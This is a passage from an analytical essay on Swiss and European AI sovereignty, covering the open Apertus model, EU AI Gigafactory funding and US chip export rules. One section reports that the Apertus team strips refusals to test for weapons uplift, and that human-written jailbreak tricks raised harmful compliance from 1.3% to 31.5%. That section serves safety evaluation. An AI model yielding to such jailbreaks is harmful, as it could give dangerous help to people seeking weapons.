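A sceptic could say that a small state does not need to train its own model. Ticino could download a Qwen model and run it on its own servers. The documents would stay in the canton, and Alibaba could not take the model back. The state would need machines for inference and perhaps for adapting the model, but not for a training run of six million GPU-hours. Even the Apertus team used a classifier based on one of Alibaba's models to filter its fine-tuning data.

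Unlike Qwen, a fully open model lets researchers look up its training data, trace an error or a bias to its source and check whether the data included the questions in a test. It also lets developers remove disputed material and train again. Auditors can repeat a short stretch of training from one saved intermediate version to check that the published data and code produce the next one. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Apertus, told Ibrahim that this openness matters in research, "especially when you need to know exactly what data was used".

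Training a model also teaches people how to train models. A state that only downloads models keeps those it already has but depends on foreign companies to publish new ones.

Openness may reduce model quality. Teo says that a truly open project has to do without some data, and that this affects performance. EPFL cites a study by the project's leaders that found virtually no performance loss on everyday tasks from respecting website owners' wishes. The two statements are compatible because the study covers only one of the restrictions, and commercial developers also use licensed and undisclosed data.

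The sceptic is largely right about everyday use. Running the model locally protects Ticino's documents, and any good downloadable model can be run that way. The case for training a fully open model rests on research, legal certainty about the data and keeping the necessary skills in the country. These are good reasons for one such project, but they do not show that every small state needs its own.

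### Releases that cannot be recalled

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a cloud provider can close a user's account. This is awkward for Hoefler, who told Lim in 2024 that AI is a dual-use technology and that tools designed for personalised healthcare could also help someone create biological weapons. He wants AI rules to be global because, like arms control, they lose their effect unless everyone takes part. He added that AI, unlike weapons, mostly does good.

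Xu and his co-authors on the Apertus team accept that anyone can train a model's refusals away after its release, so they remove the refusals themselves and test what the model can do without them, including whether it would help with chemical or biological weapons. A bad result can block the release. Anyone who downloads version 1.5 has to accept a usage policy. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page also advises users to replace their copy every six months so that requests to delete personal data take effect, but users can ignore both the policy and the advice.

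The refusals are also easy to get around. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those that used tricks written by people. According to the Apertus paper, the main defence against misuse is "capability limitations, rather than alignment". This means Apertus is fairly safe to publish because it is not very capable, and this protection will weaken if the project makes it more capable.

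Hoefler has not reconciled his support for open science with his view that AI needs global rules. He could do so most naturally by arguing that, until such rules exist, Swiss restraint would achieve little because stronger models are already free to download. That is a good defence of Apertus as it is now. But every other developer can use the same argument, which makes a global agreement harder to reach. The argument also doesn't cover a public model stronger than any other available, which Europe might produce if it pools its capacity as Hoefler wants.

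## National or European scale, and how much independence is possible

BTA paraphrases Hoefler as saying that Europe can compete "on equal terms" in supercomputing and AI if it acts as one and does not spread its capacity over dozens of small projects. BTA gives no figure for how big a pooled machine would have to be, but the EU has since set a target size.

### What equal terms would require

The EU is planning very large data centres called AI Gigafactories. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that buys supercomputers with EU and national money, sets out preliminary terms for them in *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). It wants a medium site to have the equivalent of at least 75,000 H100 processors and a large one at least 100,000. A newer, faster chip counts as several H100s. Alps is about a ninth the size of a large site.

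The difference matters most for training. At the speed per processor that the Apertus team reached on Alps, a run of 10^26 operations, the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would take:

| Machine | H100s or equivalent | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Alps | 10,752 | about a year |
| Medium Gigafactory, first phase | 25,000 | 5 months |
| Large Gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 3 months |
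| Medium Gigafactory, full scale | 75,000 | 7 weeks |
| Large Gigafactory, full scale | 100,000 | 5 to 6 weeks |

Real runs would take longer, because efficiency tends to fall as the number of processors grows. Even so, one full-scale site could train a model of this size in a few months at most, so Europe could compete on equal terms for a single training run.

Europe cannot match the leading companies' total spending. The EU hopes for up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money for all its Gigafactories over several years. The entire programme would cover less than a year of Anthropic's computing at its recent rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter, and Anthropic is only one of the hyperscalers' customers. Pooling prevents waste and makes large training runs possible, but it adds no money. Europe would have to spend several times as much to match the leading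 companies' experiments as well as their final runs.

### What the EU is paying for

The AI Factories are the older and smaller part of the programme. EuroHPC JU counts 19 of them in 16 countries, with total investment of €2.6 billion, or about €137 million each. Another 13 centres, called Antennas, are linked to them. The Commission expects a single Gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique by the European think tank Open Future.

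EuroHPC JU opened the tender for the Gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It wants four medium sites and three large ones, with the following public funding:

| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, expansion | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Total with equal national contributions | €1 billion | €2 billion | €10 billion |

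Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028.

The EU and the member states promise to spend this money on computing time once a site is running, and the companies behind the site have to finance construction themselves. Open Future explains that the EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and that the participating states must at least match them. A Gigafactory is therefore a private data centre with a large public customer, unlike the state-owned machine that Hoefler helped to design in Lugano.

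The timetable already shows how hard it is for Europe to act together. The deadline for large sites was 3 December 2026, but EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027. Member states needed more time to settle their budgets and commit funds, according to the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects the winners to start operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027, so the first sites should open in the second half of 2028.

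### Pooling or spreading?

The EU has launched a single tender for AI gigafactories with one set of rules, and 18 member states have signed a joint procurement agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU has also released a first version of a platform that gives users a single point of access to its supercomputers.

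The EU expects the AI gigafactory sites it funds to be spread across at least seven countries. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU raised the number of funded sites to seven after strong interest from bidders. Under the preliminary terms, a bid may include no more than one full-scale site per member state, and each government's pledge supports a site in one particular country.

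Seven sites are not necessarily too many. Each training run should stay at one site, but every full-scale site would be big enough for a very large run, and most experiments and inference can run anywhere. Hoefler's warning about dozens of small projects applies better to the 32 AI Factories and Antennas, though even they make sense as local help for small companies.

The first phase is a bigger worry. The tender requires a Gigafactory to have three to four times as many advanced processors as the strongest AI Factories, which implies that the strongest now have about 25,000 each. A medium site will start with the same number. If the next EU budget does not pay for the expansion, Europe will get four more machines of a size it already had in 2026.

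Governments would also have to agree on who uses the computing time. If they bought a third of a large site, or about 33,000 processors, one project could complete a run of 10^26 operations in roughly four months, but it would need the entire public share for that time. Every government that had paid would have to tell its own universities and start-ups to wait. The Swiss have already debated this kind of question over a much smaller run on Alps, with only one country involved. Even if Europe built all seven sites, its governments might still fail to act together as Hoefler's argument requires.

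The rest of the capacity needs customers too, and Open Future points out that these may be hyperscalers. The tender lets them serve as anchor customers, whose long contracts make a site profitable, and exempts their services from some of its sovereignty conditions. Bidders who rely on a few big customers must have a plan with deadlines for finding more European ones. Open Future sees a contradiction in using the dominant American companies to finance independence from them. The processors would be in Europe, so the arrangement is defensible if the contracts are short enough for European users to take over the chips before they become obsolete.

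### Switzerland's terms

Switzerland is outside the EU but takes part in much of this. On 10 November 2025 it signed an agreement to participate in EU programmes, retroactive to the start of that year, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland and EU sign agreement on Swiss participation in EU programmes* (2025). EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* lists a Swiss representative, so Switzerland has a voice in decisions on strategy and funding.

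The agreement covers only part of the EU's Digital Europe Programme. Swiss organisations can apply for its supercomputing and AI funding until 2027, but not for its cybersecurity and semiconductor funding, according to *Digital Europe Programme*, a page by SERI, the Swiss state secretariat for research. Switzerland can therefore share Europe's computers but has only limited access to the EU's efforts to develop its own chips.

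Switzerland cannot host a Gigafactory either, because the sites must be in EU countries and an EU-controlled organisation must lead each one. Swiss companies may join a bid or work as subcontractors, and people and companies in Switzerland will be able to use the sites. Such access is not unique to Switzerland, since Canada gained access to EuroHPC JU's computing resources when it joined on 30 October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Most of the public money for Gigafactories would come after 2027, and e2-news' *Digital Europe Programme now open to Switzerland* notes that the EU is still considering a successor to the programme that Switzerland has joined.

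Switzerland contributes through Alps. CSCS leads HEARTS, a Swiss Antenna meant to open Alps to start-ups, small companies and public bodies from Switzerland and the rest of Europe. HEARTS will offer inference and help with adapting models, including models for sensitive medical data. It works closely with the LUMI AI Factory in Finland.

### Schulthess: build in the north

In Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*, CSCS director Thomas Schulthess says that Switzerland will "never operate data centres" of several hundred megawatts as Microsoft and Google do. He wants to put the large machines in Finland, Norway and Sweden and use Swiss sites for innovative pilot projects. These countries have large hydroelectric plants, far from the cities, that already supply mines and paper mills. His model is LUMI, a supercomputer that a consortium of ten countries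 runs in a former Finnish paper factory, where the building, power supply and cooling were already in place.

Hoefler's best argument is that electricity takes longer to arrange than computers. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon write in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that a company can design and build a very large data centre in a few months, whereas new power plants and transmission lines often take much longer. Building at a disused paper mill with a strong grid connection avoids that delay.

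Distance is a weak objection. Finland is some 2,000 kilometres from Lugano, and a signal travels that far through optical fibre in about a hundredth of a second, a delay no chatbot user would notice.

Hoefler could accept the whole proposal, since LUMI is an example of countries pooling their capacity. He could also argue that the proposal leaves room for a bigger machine in Switzerland. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, or perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. This is a lot for Switzerland but less than the several hundred megawatts that Schulthess rules out. The better reasons to build in the north are that it costs less and that the EU will not fund a Gigafactory in Switzerland.

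### A market that science no longer leads

Dongarra and his co-authors, three veterans of American supercomputing, doubt that public centres can compete at all. Scientific laboratories used to buy the first and largest examples of new machines and could influence their design. AI data centres are now far larger than the fastest machines on the TOP500, the ranking of the world's supercomputers, and the gap grows every year. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design some of the most advanced chips and often reserve the newest ones for their own teams and a few partners. Scientific computing has become a "specialized, policy-driven niche" that depends on hardware made for other customers.

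Simulations of climate or chemistry often need 64-bit precision, which AI can do without. A centre that buys a chip from Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 generation, instead of the older Hopper gets about four times the peak 16-bit speed for AI (4,000 trillion operations per second, up from 989 trillion) but only half the peak 64-bit speed (33 trillion, down from 67 trillion). Simulations may still run faster, because Vera Rubin moves data to and from memory more than four times as fast, and many programs spend most of their time waiting for data.

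This trend mostly suits Hoefler's purposes, because a public centre that wants to train AI models benefits from chips made for AI companies. It is worse for the simulations that machines like Alps also have to run, though his work on low-precision arithmetic could reduce that disadvantage.

He would probably also like the paper's remedy, a national programme to get the same scientific results with about a hundredth of the energy, possibly on many smaller machines that an ordinary power grid can supply. This would suit a small country with good engineers. But it is a plan for doing science well in a market that others control, and it offers little support for the idea that Europe can compete on equal terms.

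### Who controls the chips

*Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that many people in Switzerland consider true AI sovereignty out of reach. The strongest reason to agree is that pooling resources across Europe would not end the dependence on American chips. Seven European Gigafactories full of American processors would depend on American suppliers, just as Alps does.

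EuroHPC JU's preliminary terms require a Gigafactory to be "immune from extraterritorial interferences", but if its processors come from the United States, the operator must also guarantee that it complies with any American restrictions on their use. The second requirement contradicts the first and follows from a 2025 trade deal between the EU and the United States. Europe is accepting some American control in the hope of a reliable supply of processors. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure access to hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The terms only encourage bidders to consider European chips where these are competitive.

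The United States now regulates who may use advanced AI chips remotely, even when the chips are abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using NVIDIA chips in other countries without importing them. The rule is aimed at China, but a European centre that rented a large part of its machine to a Chinese company could need American permission to do so.

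The United States could write a similar rule for other countries. It has little reason to apply one to Switzerland, a paying customer, and its chipmakers would lobby against it. But sovereignty is also supposed to protect against unlikely events, and no European budget currently funds protection against this one.

### Three cases

A country's independence in computing depends on more than where the machines are. The table compares a Swiss-owned machine in Lugano that uses NVIDIA chips, a similar Swiss-owned machine in Finland, and an American company's cloud data centres in Zurich. The times are rough estimates.

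| | Lugano, Swiss-owned | Finland, Swiss-owned | Zurich, American cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the chip supply? | NVIDIA, under US export rules | NVIDIA, under US export rules | The cloud company and its suppliers, under US export rules |
| Which law applies? | Swiss | Finnish and EU, with Swiss law for the owner | Swiss for the site, US for the company |
| Who operates it? | A Swiss public centre | Probably a Finnish partner | The American company |
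| How fast could the user leave? | Years, to buy and install a new machine | Weeks to move the data, years to replace the machine | Days with portable software, months without |

The Zurich cloud does best on the last question, because a customer with portable software can move to another provider within days, whereas CSCS is tied to Alps for years. This seems to count against public ownership, but how long a user can carry on after the supplier breaks off the relationship is just as important. An American cloud company could close an account in Zurich the same day. If NVIDIA refused to sell CSCS any more chips, Alps would keep running until too many parts failed or it became too slow to be useful.

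Without its suppliers' support, even Alps would soon have problems, because faults like those that interrupted the Apertus training would accumulate. Ownership therefore gives Switzerland a few years to find another supplier. Hoefler's methods for running models on less hardware could extend that time. It will be enough only if someone outside the United States sells a competitive chip by then.

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored in Zurich. This hardly matters for public weather data, but it is a good reason to use a Swiss operator for patient records.

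The machine in Finland looks almost as safe as the one in Lugano and would probably be cheaper to run, but its weakness is political. Schulthess complained in the same interview that Switzerland could no longer play its full part in LUMI after it walked out of talks with the EU on a framework agreement, a dispute that was not about computing. Switzerland has already lost influence over a machine it helped to set up because of a quarrel with the EU, while an American cut-off of Swiss computing is still hypothetical. Owning the hardware outright, with a long contract for the site and its electricity, would protect Switzerland better than a seat in a consortium.
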